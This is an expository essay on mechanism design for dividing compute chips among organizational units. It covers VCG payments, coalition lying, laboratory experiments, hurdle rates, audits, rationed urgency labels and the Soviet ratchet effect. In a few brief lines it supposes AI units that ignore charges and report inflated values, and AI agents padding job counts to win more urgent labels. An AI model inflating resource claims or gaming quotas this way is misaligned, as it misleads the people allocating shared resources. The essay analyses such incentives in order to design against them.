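Under VCG, the units in the example pay a total of 380 dollars an hour. If they were separate companies with no central owner, that money would have to leave the group, or someone in it would have a reason to influence how much the others paid. Ideally the payments would add up to zero, with some units paying and others receiving. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* recounts Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's 1977 proof that no VCG mechanism can achieve this in every case if participants may have any preferences at all.

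An example with two units, X and Y, and one chip shows why. Suppose the chip may be worth either 0 or 6 dollars to each unit. Under a Groves mechanism, the payments add up to the two *H* terms minus the value obtained, so they balance only if the *H* terms always add up to that value. Each unit's *H* term depends on the other unit's report.

| X's value | Y's value | Value obtained, which the *H* terms must equal |
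|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

Changing X's value from 0 to 6 must add 6 to Y's term, and the same change to Y's value must add 6 to X's term. When both values change, the terms add up to 12, but the only chip produces just 6.

This is a serious problem for a group of independent participants, but much less so inside an organization, where the centre can keep the 380 dollars. The money moves from the units' budgets to the centre's, and the chips still produce 780 dollars' worth of work. Green and Laffont treat such a centre as an extra participant that absorbs any surplus or deficit.

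However, a centre can't rely on these payments to recover its costs. If C no longer wants chips, A pays only 60 dollars and B pays nothing, although all 100 chips are still in use. Each unit's payment depends on how much value the other units lose because of its request, which has little to do with the price of the hardware.

The centre can also return some of the money. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses language models to design refund rules, states the main condition that a participant's refund must not depend on its own bid, because otherwise the participant could lie to raise the refund. Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a rule that meets this condition. For each of the *n* participants, the centre works out the smallest total payment consistent with the others' reports and refunds that participant one *n*th of it.

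In the three-unit example, this returns very little. If either A or B had asked for nothing, the other two could have had all they wanted and nobody would have paid, so A and B get no refund. If C had asked for nothing, A would still have paid 60 dollars, so C gets back a third of that, or 20 dollars. The centre keeps the remaining 360 dollars.

Refunds work better in large groups. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) notes that Cavallo's rule returns nearly all the payments in single-item auctions as the number of bidders grows. Refunds are harder to design for a project that everyone can use once it is built, such as a bridge. The best earlier rule guaranteed a large group about half of the possible benefit, whatever values its members placed on the project. Guo proved that the guaranteed fraction can approach one as the group grows.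 His rule estimates how far the group's total value falls short of the project's cost by replacing each participant's report with one drawn from the others. It then estimates the error in that estimate, then the error in the correction, and so on. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log *n*, where *n* is the number of participants. This is extremely slow, since log log *n* is only about 2.6 for a million participants. The result settles a theoretical question open since 2012, but it offers little to an organization with a dozen divisions.

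### Units that lie together

Honesty is the best policy for each unit alone, but two units may gain by coordinating their lies. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows this with a yes-or-no decision. In a compute version of the example, the centre is considering a software change that would cost A 3 dollars an hour and be worth 1 dollar an hour each to B and C. Honest reports add up to −1, so the centre rejects the change. If B and C each claim 3 dollars, the reports add up to 3 and the centre goes ahead. Neither B nor C pays anything, because if either one's report is left out, the other two add up to zero, which is enough for the change to pass.

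The lie is risky if B and C have misjudged A. If the change costs A 5 dollars, the reports add up to 1 and the change still passes. But without B's report the total would have been −2, so B pays 2 dollars for a change worth 1, and so does C.

With chips, understating a request can lower someone else's payment. If B asks for 40 chips instead of 50, it gets the same 40 and still pays 160 dollars, but A's payment falls from 220 to 160. If C also withdraws its request, A and B pay nothing. The division is still the best one, but the centre now sees requests for exactly 100 chips and concludes that it has no shortage. B and C have given up nothing so far, so the favour is easy to do and easy to return another week.

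Green and Laffont proved that no rule can reach the best decision, make honesty the best policy for each unit and prevent coalitions from gaining by lying, even if the centre only has to guard against coalitions of one particular size. If the centre knows which units work together, it can treat them as one. Otherwise its best protection is a large number of units, because the chance that any small coalition can gain more than a given amount per member approaches zero as the number of units grows. This protection works better for a cluster with thousands of independent users than for a company with three big divisions.

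They also thought coalitions would have trouble holding together, because each member does best by being honest whatever the others report. It takes experiments to find out whether people who have agreed to lie then break their agreement.

### Laboratory tests

*An Experimental Study of Incentive Pay Schemes, Communication, and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Waller and Bishop, 1990) compared a Groves scheme with one that paid people for their own division's profit. Reports were more honest under the Groves scheme, but even then only 48% were truthful, while 33% overstated the division's productivity and 19% understated it. In later experiments by Chee Chow and colleagues, the Groves scheme also did better than most alternatives. However, the comparison was weak because none of those alternatives was designed for divisions that compete for the same resource.

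Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2008), in *Groves Mechanism vs. Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, compared the Groves mechanism with profit sharing and let some participants talk first. A 2006 draft describes the design in detail. The participants were 198 students and employees of a German technical university. Each played a division manager, and a computer played the centre. After 12 practice rounds against a simulated partner, each person played ten paid rounds with the same anonymous partner. In every round, each manager learned their own division's productivity, a number from 1.4 to 2.1, and reported a figure to the centre. The computer then divided 120 units of a resource between them in the way that would be best if both reports were true.

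Under the Groves scheme, a manager earned 10% of the sum of their own division's actual profit and the other division's reported profit. Under profit sharing, each manager earned 10% of the two divisions' combined actual profit. In some groups, partners could chat by computer before each report, for three and a half minutes at first and less later. In one Groves group with chat, each manager also had a 10% chance of being audited in each round and lost that round's points if the audited report was false.

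The table gives a manager's points under the Groves scheme when both divisions have a true productivity of 1.8.

| This manager's report | Partner reports 1.8 | Partner reports 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (honest) | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 10.2 |

Both managers earn more if both overstate (10.2) than if both are honest (8.4). But a manager whose partner overstates can earn still more by being honest (10.8), so in theory no agreement to overstate should last.

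| Scheme | Honest reports | Overstated reports | Centre's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44% | 37% | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 22% | 73% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64% | 31% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 49% | 32% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73% | 19% | 0.63 |

The last column shows how much less the centre earned, after paying the managers, than it would have with honest reports. For comparison, the centre earns 67.2 when both managers are honest and have a productivity of 1.8.

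Managers in the Groves group with chat kept about 96% of their agreements to overstate, and broke them no more often in the final rounds, when they had nothing left to gain from a partner's goodwill. Audits made lying rarer, but managers who still agreed to lie kept those agreements 94% of the time. In the group without chat, both partners overstated in only 33 of 190 cases, so most of that group's false reports were probably mistakes.

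Chat had the opposite effect under profit sharing, because it helped managers coordinate. If both overstate by the same amount, the division usually stays the same, so they only have to avoid overstating by different amounts. Managers reached an efficient equilibrium in 30% of cases without chat and 75% with it. The centre lost significantly less under profit sharing with chat than under any version of the Groves scheme. Without chat, profit sharing also did better on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

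These results are strong evidence against using the Groves scheme in a centre whose division heads talk every week. But the experiment used a version with *H* set at zero, in which a partner's exaggeration directly raises a manager's pay. Under VCG, each manager in the example would earn 2.2 points if both were honest, 1.0 if both reported 2.1, and 3.8 if both reported 1.4. Managers who could talk would therefore have reason to agree to understate, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would also have kept to that agreement.

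Much of the centre's loss also came from higher pay rather than bad decisions. If both managers have a productivity of 1.8 and report 2.1, the resource is still divided equally and the centre loses 3.6 in extra pay. An organization that uses scores only for evaluation would avoid most of that cost, but it would still incur the loss that arises when true productivities differ. If productivities are 1.5 and 2.1 and both managers report 2.1, the equal split produces a profit of 84 instead of 102.

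The conditions were kind to profit sharing as well. There were only two managers, so each felt a good part of the effect of a bad report, and neither had to work to make the division succeed. A company with 50 units would have to give each a much smaller share, and it would also have the problem of shirking. (Shirking is no argument for the Groves scheme, though. Arnold and colleagues cite studies which found that the scheme is no longer the best choice once managers can hide how hard they work.)

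No firm is known to have paid its managers by a Groves mechanism. Arnold and colleagues write that this "is not observed in compensation practice" and suggest that collusion is part of the reason. That is plausible, but the difficulty of explaining the scheme may have put firms off before anyone had a chance to collude.

### Hard sums and confusing bills

VCG requires the centre to find the best division of all the chips, and then to find it again with each unit left out. This is easy when chips are interchangeable and each extra chip adds no more value than the last, because the centre can give chips to the highest-value uses first. It is much harder when jobs need bundles that are useless unless complete, such as 64 chips in one building with a certain amount of storage. With 50 such jobs, there are more than a quadrillion combinations to consider. Good software can rule out most of them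 without checking each one, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time.

A centre might use a quick rule that usually finds a good division, but VCG payments may then not reward honesty. Suppose A has one job that needs 60 chips and is worth 540 dollars an hour, while B and C each have one that needs 50 chips and is worth 300. The best choice is to run B's and C's jobs, which are worth 600 dollars an hour together. A quick rule that starts with the highest value per chip picks A's job, which leaves too few chips for either of the others. A has displaced 600 dollars' worth of work, so it pays 600 for a job worth 540. A would have done better to claim that its job was worth only 300, because it would then have received no chips and paid nothing.

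Users also find the rule hard to follow. In the three-unit example, A pays an average of 3.67 dollars a chip and B pays 4 dollars, for identical chips at the same time. Groves noticed that his rule charges enterprises different prices and called this "unconventional". The difference would be awkward to explain to B's manager, who can't check the bill without seeing what everyone else reported. After their experiment, Arnold and colleagues asked participants in the Groves groups which report would earn them the most if they already knew their partner's. Only 63% of those who had played without chat, and 50% of those who had played with it, chose the honest one, despite 12 rounds of practice. A dominant strategy is meant to save people from working out what others will do, but they still have to recognize it. Google's internal market charges teams a market price instead, and earlier compute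 auctions also avoided VCG.

### Units that don't care about the score

Groves assumed that a manager will change a report to gain even one extra penny. He acknowledged that a stronger reward would probably motivate people better, but left this out of his model. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, criticised much of the earlier work on dividing resources within firms for the opposite fault, that nothing in the models made managers care how much of the resource they got. Managers who don't care have no reason to lie, so the centre can just ask them.

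Harris and colleagues therefore needed a model in which managers do care. In their solution, the centre announces a schedule of transfer prices, and each division chooses one. That choice determines how much of the resource the division gets. Its manager receives a fixed salary minus the cost of the resource at the chosen price. This scheme is best when the firm can always produce enough of the resource. When capacity may run out, as it can with a fixed stock of chips, the firm needs a similar but more complicated scheme.

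A unit that wants chips but cares little about its score is the hardest to get honest reports from. Let *w* again be the weight a unit gives to charges relative to results. When B claims 10 dollars a chip, it gains 60 dollars' worth of work and pays 90 dollars more, so B benefits from lying if *w* is less than two thirds. In effect, VCG leads B to report 6/*w* dollars a chip, which is the most it would be willing to pay, rather than what its work is worth to the organization.

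If every unit has the same *w*, all the reports rise in proportion and the chips are still allocated correctly. If the weights differ, some chips go to the wrong units. For example, if A's manager treats the budget as their own money and B's manager gives it half as much weight, B reports 12 dollars to A's 9 and takes ten of A's chips. An AI unit with a *w* of zero would be willing to report any value, however high.

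## Can requests be screened without payments?

A unit that ignores charges still wants chips, so the centre can discourage padding by refusing some requests. Economists worked out this logic for investment money, where *capital rationing* means that a head office funds fewer projects than would pay for themselves.

### Refusing some good projects

Suppose a unit proposes a project that will yield $100,000. The chips it needs are worth either $60,000 or $90,000 in other uses, with equal chance, and only the unit knows which. The project is worth running either way. If the centre funds any request up to $90,000, the unit always asks for $90,000 and the centre keeps $10,000. When the true cost is $60,000, the unit has $30,000 left over to spend on minor experiments or to make its work easier.

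If the centre commits to fund at most 60, the unit can go ahead only when the project is cheap. The centre then keeps 40 half the time, or 20 on average, twice as much as before. It gives up the 10 it would have gained from each expensive project. A centre that knew the true cost would keep 25 on average.

Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, call the leftover 30 organizational slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum the task needs. Slack and rationing are both wasteful, and a centre that lacks the unit's information can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If *p* is the chance that the project needs only 60, the 60 limit earns 40 × *p* on average and funding everything earns 10, so the limit is better when *p* is above one quarter.

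In this example, the centre doesn't gain from a compromise in which it draws lots to fund requests for 90 half the time. A unit whose project needs less would also ask for 90, unless the centre offered it 15 of slack for admitting the lower need. With the lottery and this slack, the centre's average would fall from 20 to 15.

Slack isn't always a complete loss, however. If the unit's minor experiments were worth more than two thirds of what their chips cost, the organization would do better to fund every request. Slack can also give managers a reason to search for new projects, as Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) point out. Under the 60 limit, a unit that cuts a project's cost from 90 to 60 gets it funded, but it gains nothing more by cutting the cost to 50 if it reports the saving.

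### How a hurdle rate does the same job

A *hurdle rate* is the minimum return the centre requires before it funds a project. When the yield is known to be 100, a limit of 60 is the same as a hurdle rate of 67%, because 100 is 67% more than 60. The table adds a third possible cost, 75, and all three are equally likely.

| Most the centre will fund | Equivalent hurdle rate | Centre keeps if cost is 60 | If cost is 75 | If cost is 90 | Average |
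|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 75 | 33% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 11% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

The best limit is now 75. It leaves the cheapest project with 15 of slack and excludes the most expensive one, so both kinds of waste remain. Antle and Eppen found the same pattern in their model, where the best rule is a hurdle rate above the cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, and textbooks tell firms to accept any project with a higher return. The example ignores interest, so its cost of capital is zero, and a project that costs 90 and yields 100 would pass the textbook test.

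Screening by return requires the centre to be able to check the yield. If the unit supplies both the cost and the yield, it can claim that a project costing 90 will yield 150, which also clears a 67% hurdle. The method therefore works better for serving paying customers than for research, where nobody can verify the yield in advance.

The centre also has to keep to its rule. Once it has turned down a project that really costs 90, it could gain 10 by relenting. This temptation arises before it has spent anything, whereas soft budgets are usually relaxed after a project has begun. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* (1997) compares a high hurdle rate with a fixed budget and finds that both need something to stop the firm from expanding its investment afterwards. A fixed budget provides some protection, because the firm must bear the cost of raising more capital before it can invest more.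 The centre can protect itself in a similar way by promising the chips to other units.

### A limit that units can exceed at the risk of an audit

The centre need not refuse every expensive project if it can pay to check whether the expense is genuine. In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) studied how firms allocate capital when managers have private information. According to the summary in Malenko's *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (2018), the best procedure gives a division manager an initial spending limit, which the manager can raise at the risk of being audited.

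In the earlier example, where the project costs 60 or 90, audits can screen requests if running the project is worth 30 to the unit in experience and reputation. The centre grants requests for 60 without an audit. It audits 60% of requests for 90, at a cost of 6 each, and cancels the project if the true cost is 60. A unit whose project costs 60 gets 30 by asking for 60. If it asks for 90, it has a 40% chance of getting both the project and the slack, worth 60 together, for an average of 24, so it does better by telling the truth. The centre keeps 40 when the project costs 60 and, after paying for audits, an average of 6.4 when it costs 90. Its overall average is 23.2, compared with 20 when it refused all requests for 90.

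The threat of cancellation works only if the unit wants the project for itself. If it cared only about slack, cancellation would take away nothing it could have had by reporting honestly, so the centre would have to audit every request for 90. The average would then be 22, still better than refusing.

Harris and Raviv found that firms in this position can invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't. If spending above a limit triggers an audit, for example, a unit with poor projects will still spend up to the limit, while one with excellent projects may stop there to avoid the audit.

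Malenko extends the analysis to a manager who receives projects at random times and enjoys spending for its own sake. Under certain conditions, the best scheme gives the manager a spending account that headquarters refills at a steady rate. The manager pays for small projects from this account without approval. Headquarters audits every project above a set size, even if the account could cover it, and pays the full amount if the audit confirms the project's size. Only large projects are worth auditing, because an audit costs the same whatever the project's size, but paying for a large project from the account would drain it and distort the manager's later choices.

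This would suit a cluster well. British operators reported that a review takes 60 to 100 person-hours, which makes sense for a month-long training run but not for using a few chips for an afternoon. A unit might try to avoid review by splitting a large run into small jobs, but each job would still draw on the unit's account. Apple's daily limit on AI spending, with appeals to senior leaders, works in roughly the same way, though appeals work as well as audits only if the leaders can tell real needs from invented ones.

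An organization that gives its units accounts must also decide what happens to unspent funds. In *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Siemroth (2023) derives rules for an organization whose units can misuse their budgets. Under the best rules, a unit can carry over some, but not necessarily all, of its unspent budget, and in most cases the organization audits only large spending.

### The hurdle rates that firms use

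Surveys have long found hurdle rates well above the cost of capital. For *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, Poterba and Summers (1995) wrote to the chief executives of the thousand largest American companies in autumn 1990 and got 228 usable replies. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, while American shares had returned about 7% a year since the mid-1920s and corporate bonds less than 2%. Most firms used several rates, and the highest was on average 11.2 percentage points above the lowest. The few who explained the difference suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a new market, got the low rates.

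In *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) matched the answers of 127 finance chiefs to their companies' financial data. The average hurdle rate was 15%, against a cost of capital of about 8%. The gap was smaller in a 2017 survey of 306 finance executives reported by the magazine CFO (2017), where the median hurdle rate was 12% and the median cost of capital was 9.8%.

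Part of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital comes from how firms account for overhead. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates that managers mentioned in calls with investors from 2002 to 2021. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while firms' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. But many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's budget and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Where the budget clearly included all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, which leaves a gap of about three points to explain rather than seven.

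Firms do seem to apply these rates. When a firm's gap widened by one point, its investment rate fell by 0.8 points over the following year. Firms with higher hurdle rates also reported higher returns on finished projects, although that comparison covers only 211 of them.

### Scarce managers, optimism and risk

Antle and Eppen's model predicts a high hurdle rate, but so do several other theories. The best supported is that managers' time is scarce. Jagannathan and colleagues found that the firms with the highest hurdle rates tended to have plenty of cash but too few qualified people, so they turned down profitable projects to be ready for better ones. Many of the finance chiefs they surveyed said that operational constraints affected which projects their firms could take on, and these firms set their hurdle rates further above their cost of capital than others did (Love, 2017, *Why Do Companies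 Turn Down Profitable Investments?*).

If that is the reason, the hurdle is an opportunity cost and would stay high even if every request were honest. A compute centre that values chips at 6 dollars an hour has already counted their scarcity, so it should add a further margin only to deter padding. If it values them at an accounting cost of 2 dollars an hour, a high hurdle may just be a rough correction for the wrong price.

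Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms with trouble raising money added less to their cost of capital, whereas Gormsen and Huber found that such firms added more. The two studies used different samples and measures, so their findings may not conflict.

Optimism is another possible explanation for high hurdle rates. It is close to padding, since a head office often can't tell a hopeful forecast from a dishonest one. Poterba and Summers explain why a high hurdle corrects for it poorly. Suppose two projects each cost 100 and are worth 110 at a cost of capital of 8%, one paying out evenly over five years and the other over ten, and their sponsors overstate every payment by 10%. At a hurdle rate of 15%, the five-year project appears to be worth about 102 and passes, while the ten-year project appears to be worth about 91 and fails. Cutting both forecasts by the same percentage would have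 treated the projects alike. A research lab that uses a high hurdle to guard against exaggeration will likewise favour work that pays off soon.

Gormsen and Huber show that optimism isn't needed to explain the average level of hurdle rates once head-office costs are counted, though they don't rule it out. They also recorded how managers defended a high or unchanging rate on 123 calls. The most common argument, from 59% of firms, was that such a rate helps create value, and 33% mentioned risk. Many managers said that a stable rate keeps investment prudent and prevents empire building, which is the closest argument in this evidence to Antle and Eppen's reason.

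Risk certainly plays some part, though Poterba and Summers found no link between hurdle rates and how strongly a firm's shares move with the market, the standard textbook measure of risk. The later studies found higher hurdle rates at firms with more firm-specific risk, which investors can reduce by holding shares in many companies but managers can't, because their careers depend on one. Barry, Carlin and colleagues add in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* that a firm can use a high hurdle rate to win better terms from suppliers, by pointing out that the project won't go ahead otherwise. This helps when the centre rents chips from a cloud provider, but not when it already owns them, because there is no supplier to bargain with.

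None of these studies measured how much divisions padded their requests. They show that firms ration and that rationing reduces investment, but not that firms ration to deter exaggeration or that rationing deters it.

Most firms also change their hurdle rates less than once in five years, according to Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025). A fixed rule is easier to defend against people who plead for exceptions, but it would allocate chips badly from hour to hour, because the value of a chip elsewhere can be 6 dollars by day and almost nothing at night.

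### Rationing the word "urgent"

A centre that makes many small decisions can limit the claims a unit makes instead of the resources it gets. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed giving each participant a budget of claims that matches how often each claim is expected to be true.

Suppose a unit submits ten jobs, three of them urgent. Moving to the front of the queue saves a job 24 minutes, which is worth 16 dollars if the job is urgent and 3.20 dollars if it is ordinary. If urgent labels are free and unlimited, the unit will label all ten jobs urgent. If the centre allows only three labels, the unit has to choose which three jobs get them.

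| Requests the unit labels urgent | Value to the unit (dollars) |
|---|---|
| The three urgent ones | 48.00 |
| Two urgent, one ordinary | 35.20 |
| One urgent, two ordinary | 22.40 |
| Three ordinary ones | 9.60 |

The unit does best by being honest, even though no money changes hands. It doesn't need to care about credits, only to prefer that its urgent work goes first, so the method is promising for AI units that ignore prices.

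But a unit will not always have exactly three urgent requests in ten. Suppose each request has a 30% chance of being urgent, independently of the others. If only two are urgent, the unit must put its third "urgent" label on an ordinary request, and if five are urgent, it must label two of them ordinary. On average, 1.1 labels in ten will be wrong. With 100 requests, an average of 3.6 will be wrong, and with 1,000, 11.6, or little more than 1%. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in general that the loss from private information becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original paper but confirmed that the fraction of lies still shrinks towards zero.

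The result requires many similar decisions that are independent of one another. A lab that starts four giant training runs a year makes too few decisions, and a team's decisions aren't independent if a conference deadline makes all its jobs urgent in the same week. The example also assumes that the unit sees all its requests before labeling any. If they arrive one at a time, a cautious unit will hold back labels for emergencies and then use the leftover labels on ordinary work at the end of the month.

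The centre must also know how often requests are really urgent. If the true rate is 50% and the centre allows 30%, a fifth of the labels will be wrong however many requests there are. If the centre asks the unit for the rate, the unit has the same incentive to exaggerate. The centre can instead estimate the rate from comparable units or from records of losses from past delays. It also has to know how much an urgent job is worth in each unit, because the labels only rank jobs within a unit.

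NERSC's premium queue works similarly, with a charge that rises for heavy users. A project that needs more priority can still pay for it, which is useful when the centre has misjudged the rate.

Each unit's ration of urgent labels should be a fixed number, not a percentage of the jobs it submits. Under a 30% rule, a unit could get three more urgent labels by submitting ten trivial jobs, which an AI agent could generate in seconds.

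## What happens when honesty today raises tomorrow's target?

A centre that sets quotas from past records gives its units a reason to shape those records. Soviet planners had this problem for decades. They gave each factory an output target and paid a bonus for meeting it. A manager therefore wanted a low target and plenty of materials and labour, and could argue for both by making the factory look less productive than it was. Planners could hire expert assessors to check, but the two sides still haggled over the figures.

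The planners couldn't drop the targets and simply pay each factory for whatever it produced. As Weitzman explains in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), they needed to know roughly what each factory would make, because other factories depended on its output. A centre that schedules chips needs forecasts for much the same reason.

### A bonus for a better forecast

In 1971 the Soviet Union began to pay factories for volunteering higher targets. Planners first announced a tentative target *T* and a tentative bonus. The factory then chose its own target *t*, higher or lower, and later produced an amount *y*. Its bonus changed from the tentative figure by

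*b*(*t* − *T*) + *a*(*y* − *t*) if it met its target

*b*(*t* − *T*) − *c*(*t* − *y*) if it fell short

The rate *a* has to be lower than *b*, and *c* has to be higher. Official guidelines set *a* at least 30% below *b* and *c* at least 30% above it.

Suppose the rates are *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, in thousands of roubles a tonne, and the tentative target is 80 tonnes. A manager who knows that the factory will make 100 tonnes earns the largest bonus by naming 100, which adds 6,000 roubles. Naming 90 adds only 5,000, because the last ten tonnes earn the lower rate *a*. Naming 110 adds only 3,000, because of the penalty for the shortfall.

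Most managers can't be certain of their output. Let *m* be the chance of missing the target, and suppose the manager considers raising it by one more tonne. If the factory makes that tonne, it earns *b* instead of *a*, a gain of *b* − *a*. If not, the factory collects *b* for the promise but pays *c* for the shortfall, a loss of *c* − *b*. The manager keeps raising the target until the average gain equals the average loss:

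(1 − *m*)(*b* − *a*) = *m*(*c* − *b*), which gives *m* = (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

With these rates, *m* is 0.1/0.4, so the manager names a target the factory will miss one time in four. The table shows the effect when output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 tonnes.

| Target the manager names (tonnes) | Chance of missing it | Average addition to the bonus (thousand roubles) |
|---|---|---|
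| 80 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 1/4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 4.0 |
| 110 | 3/4 | 2.5 |

The planners thus get a cautious forecast, but they know how cautious it is. If *b* is halfway between *a* and *c*, the manager names the level that the factory is as likely to miss as to beat. A manager who dislikes risk will name a lower level, and planners can't tell how much lower without knowing how strong that dislike is.

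Extra effort makes the targets more reliable. Suppose the extra effort to make up a missing tonne costs the manager the equivalent of 400 roubles, less than the 600-rouble penalty. Then 0.4 replaces *c* in the formula. The manager names a target of 100 tonnes, which ordinary effort would miss half the time, and works harder whenever output would otherwise fall short.

Weitzman also worked out that the rates should be in proportion to what a promised tonne is worth, what an unexpected one is worth, and what a missing one costs. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set them. Some factories reportedly had trouble understanding the scheme, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it.

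Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) tested a bonus designed to draw out honest forecasts. Subjects helped set their own budgets and then performed a production task. Some worked for a superior who didn't know how much they could produce. The researchers measured slack as the gap between a subject's expected performance and the budget. The truth-inducing bonus reduced slack significantly compared with a scheme that rewarded low budgets, but only when the superior didn't know what subjects could produce. This supports the theory, since a superior who already knows that doesn't need a bonus to find out.

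### When this year's result sets next year's target

The derivation treats each year separately. In practice, planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that did noticeably well could expect a higher target. The *ratchet effect* occurs when people hold back because good performance or low use now would lead to a harsher target or a smaller quota later.

The ratchet effect also appears outside planned economies. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote an employee of an American tyre factory who was interviewed for a book published in 1931. The employee said that pieceworkers in one department had raised their earnings to 12 dollars a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. After that, they took care not to earn more than 7 dollars a day.

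*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a factory manager who weighs a bigger bonus now against harder targets later. In a simple version, the bonus is 1 rouble for each tonne above the target, and each year the target moves halfway towards the latest result. One extra tonne this year earns 1 rouble, but it raises the target by half a tonne next year, a quarter of a tonne the year after, and so on. If the manager discounts future money by 10% a year, the lost bonuses add up to 83 kopecks, so the extra tonne is worth only 17 kopecks to the manager. If the target moved only a tenth of the way each year, the extra tonne would be worth 50 kopecks.

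That manager at least knows how the target will move. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners usually don't commit to any rule, and study what happens when they do what seems best each time. Their planner can't tell productive factories from unproductive ones and wants both to operate. An unproductive factory never earns more than it needs to keep going, so it has no reason to hide its productivity. A productive factory earns more than that only while the planner is unsure which kind it is. It therefore weighs what it would lose by producing little this year against what it would gain next year if the planner still thought it was unproductive.

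If hiding is cheap enough, every productive factory hides. The planner can respond by paying a higher bonus at the start, which usually makes hiding more expensive. In some cases the planner's best option is to set terms so harsh that unproductive factories close, because a productive one could then hide only by producing nothing. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship in which the agent may quit after the first period and also found that agents of different ability often behave alike at the start.

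### Do people hold back in experiments?

In the first laboratory test, by Ananish Chaudhuri in 1998, most subjects revealed what they could do even when it would count against them. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in real life. Their subjects learned to hide their ability, but only gradually, and some never did. Paying subjects five times as much led to significantly more strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and factories made managers play more strategically but had little effect on students.

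Charness and colleagues used a simpler game with 159 participants in France, who played workers and firms. A worker rented a food stand from a firm and kept the takings after paying a fee. Able workers earned 35 points in the first stage if they produced a lot and 22.5 if they produced little. The firm saw the output and then set a low or a high fee for a second stage that counted double. An able worker who revealed their ability by producing a lot could expect the high fee and 34 more points, for a total of 69, while one who produced little could expect the low fee and 70 more, for a total of 92.5.

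| Market | Able workers who held back | Firms charging the high fee after high output | Firms charging the high fee after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker, no switching | 61% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 94% | 46% |

In practice rounds with only one stage, able workers in the first group chose high output 93% of the time, so they understood that holding back cost them money.

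When there were two firms for each worker, able workers could safely reveal their ability, because a firm that charged them more would lose them to the other. After they produced a lot, at least one firm offered them a low fee 97% of the time. When there were two workers for each firm, the firms did use what they learned to charge able workers more, but a worker who held back to get a lower fee couldn't count on being hired again.

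A unit inside an organization usually deals with one centre and expects to deal with it again next year, so its situation is closest to the first group's. The experiment had only two stages and two levels of output, so the 61% is not an estimate of how much real units hold back. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Charness and colleagues knew of only one econometric study, of farm leases, and it found limited signs of a ratchet.

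### When a forecast brings resources

Weitzman assumed that a factory's inputs were fixed, so its forecast affected only its bonus. But a centre with scarce chips wants forecasts so that it can decide who gets the chips. Loeb and Magat (1978), in *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management*, objected that the Soviet bonus no longer leads divisions to forecast honestly when forecasts determine who gets resources, because a division can gain by overstating what it would do with them.

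Suppose the centre gives chips to the units that forecast the highest value per chip, and pays each unit bonus points at the Soviet rates for every dollar of results. If C honestly says that its chips are worth 4 dollars an hour each, it gets no chips and earns no points. If it claims 6.10 dollars, it outranks B and gets 40 chips. It then promises 244 dollars an hour and delivers 160, so it earns 0.3 × 244 − 0.6 × 84, or about 23 points. As before, this lie costs the organization 80 dollars an hour. C gains from any claim that outranks B and is below 8 dollars, so B can keep its chips only by exaggerating too.

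The centre could raise the penalty. At *c* = 0.9, C no longer gains by outranking B, though B and A will name results that they expect to miss only one time in seven. If C's work were worth 5 dollars a chip instead of 4, *c* would have to be 1.8. The closer C's work is to B's in value, the harsher the penalty has to be, although the organization also loses less if C outranks B anyway. None of this helps if nobody can measure the results, as with much research. Loeb and Magat preferred a Groves mechanism, which would charge C for the work that B loses.

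*Using budgets for performance evaluation* describes an experiment with a more hopeful result. When superiors used budgets both to allocate resources and to judge performance, subordinates stopped building in slack, worked harder and did better at the task. People have reason to promise more if it might win them resources, and to keep the promise if they will be judged on it later. But slack comes from promising too little, and a centre short of chips has more to fear from units that promise too much. The C example shows that a penalty can be too weak to prevent overpromising.

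### Use it or lose it

Many managers will recognize the ratchet effect from budgets that shrink when they aren't spent. A centre creates the same problem when it cuts the quota of any unit that leaves chips idle.

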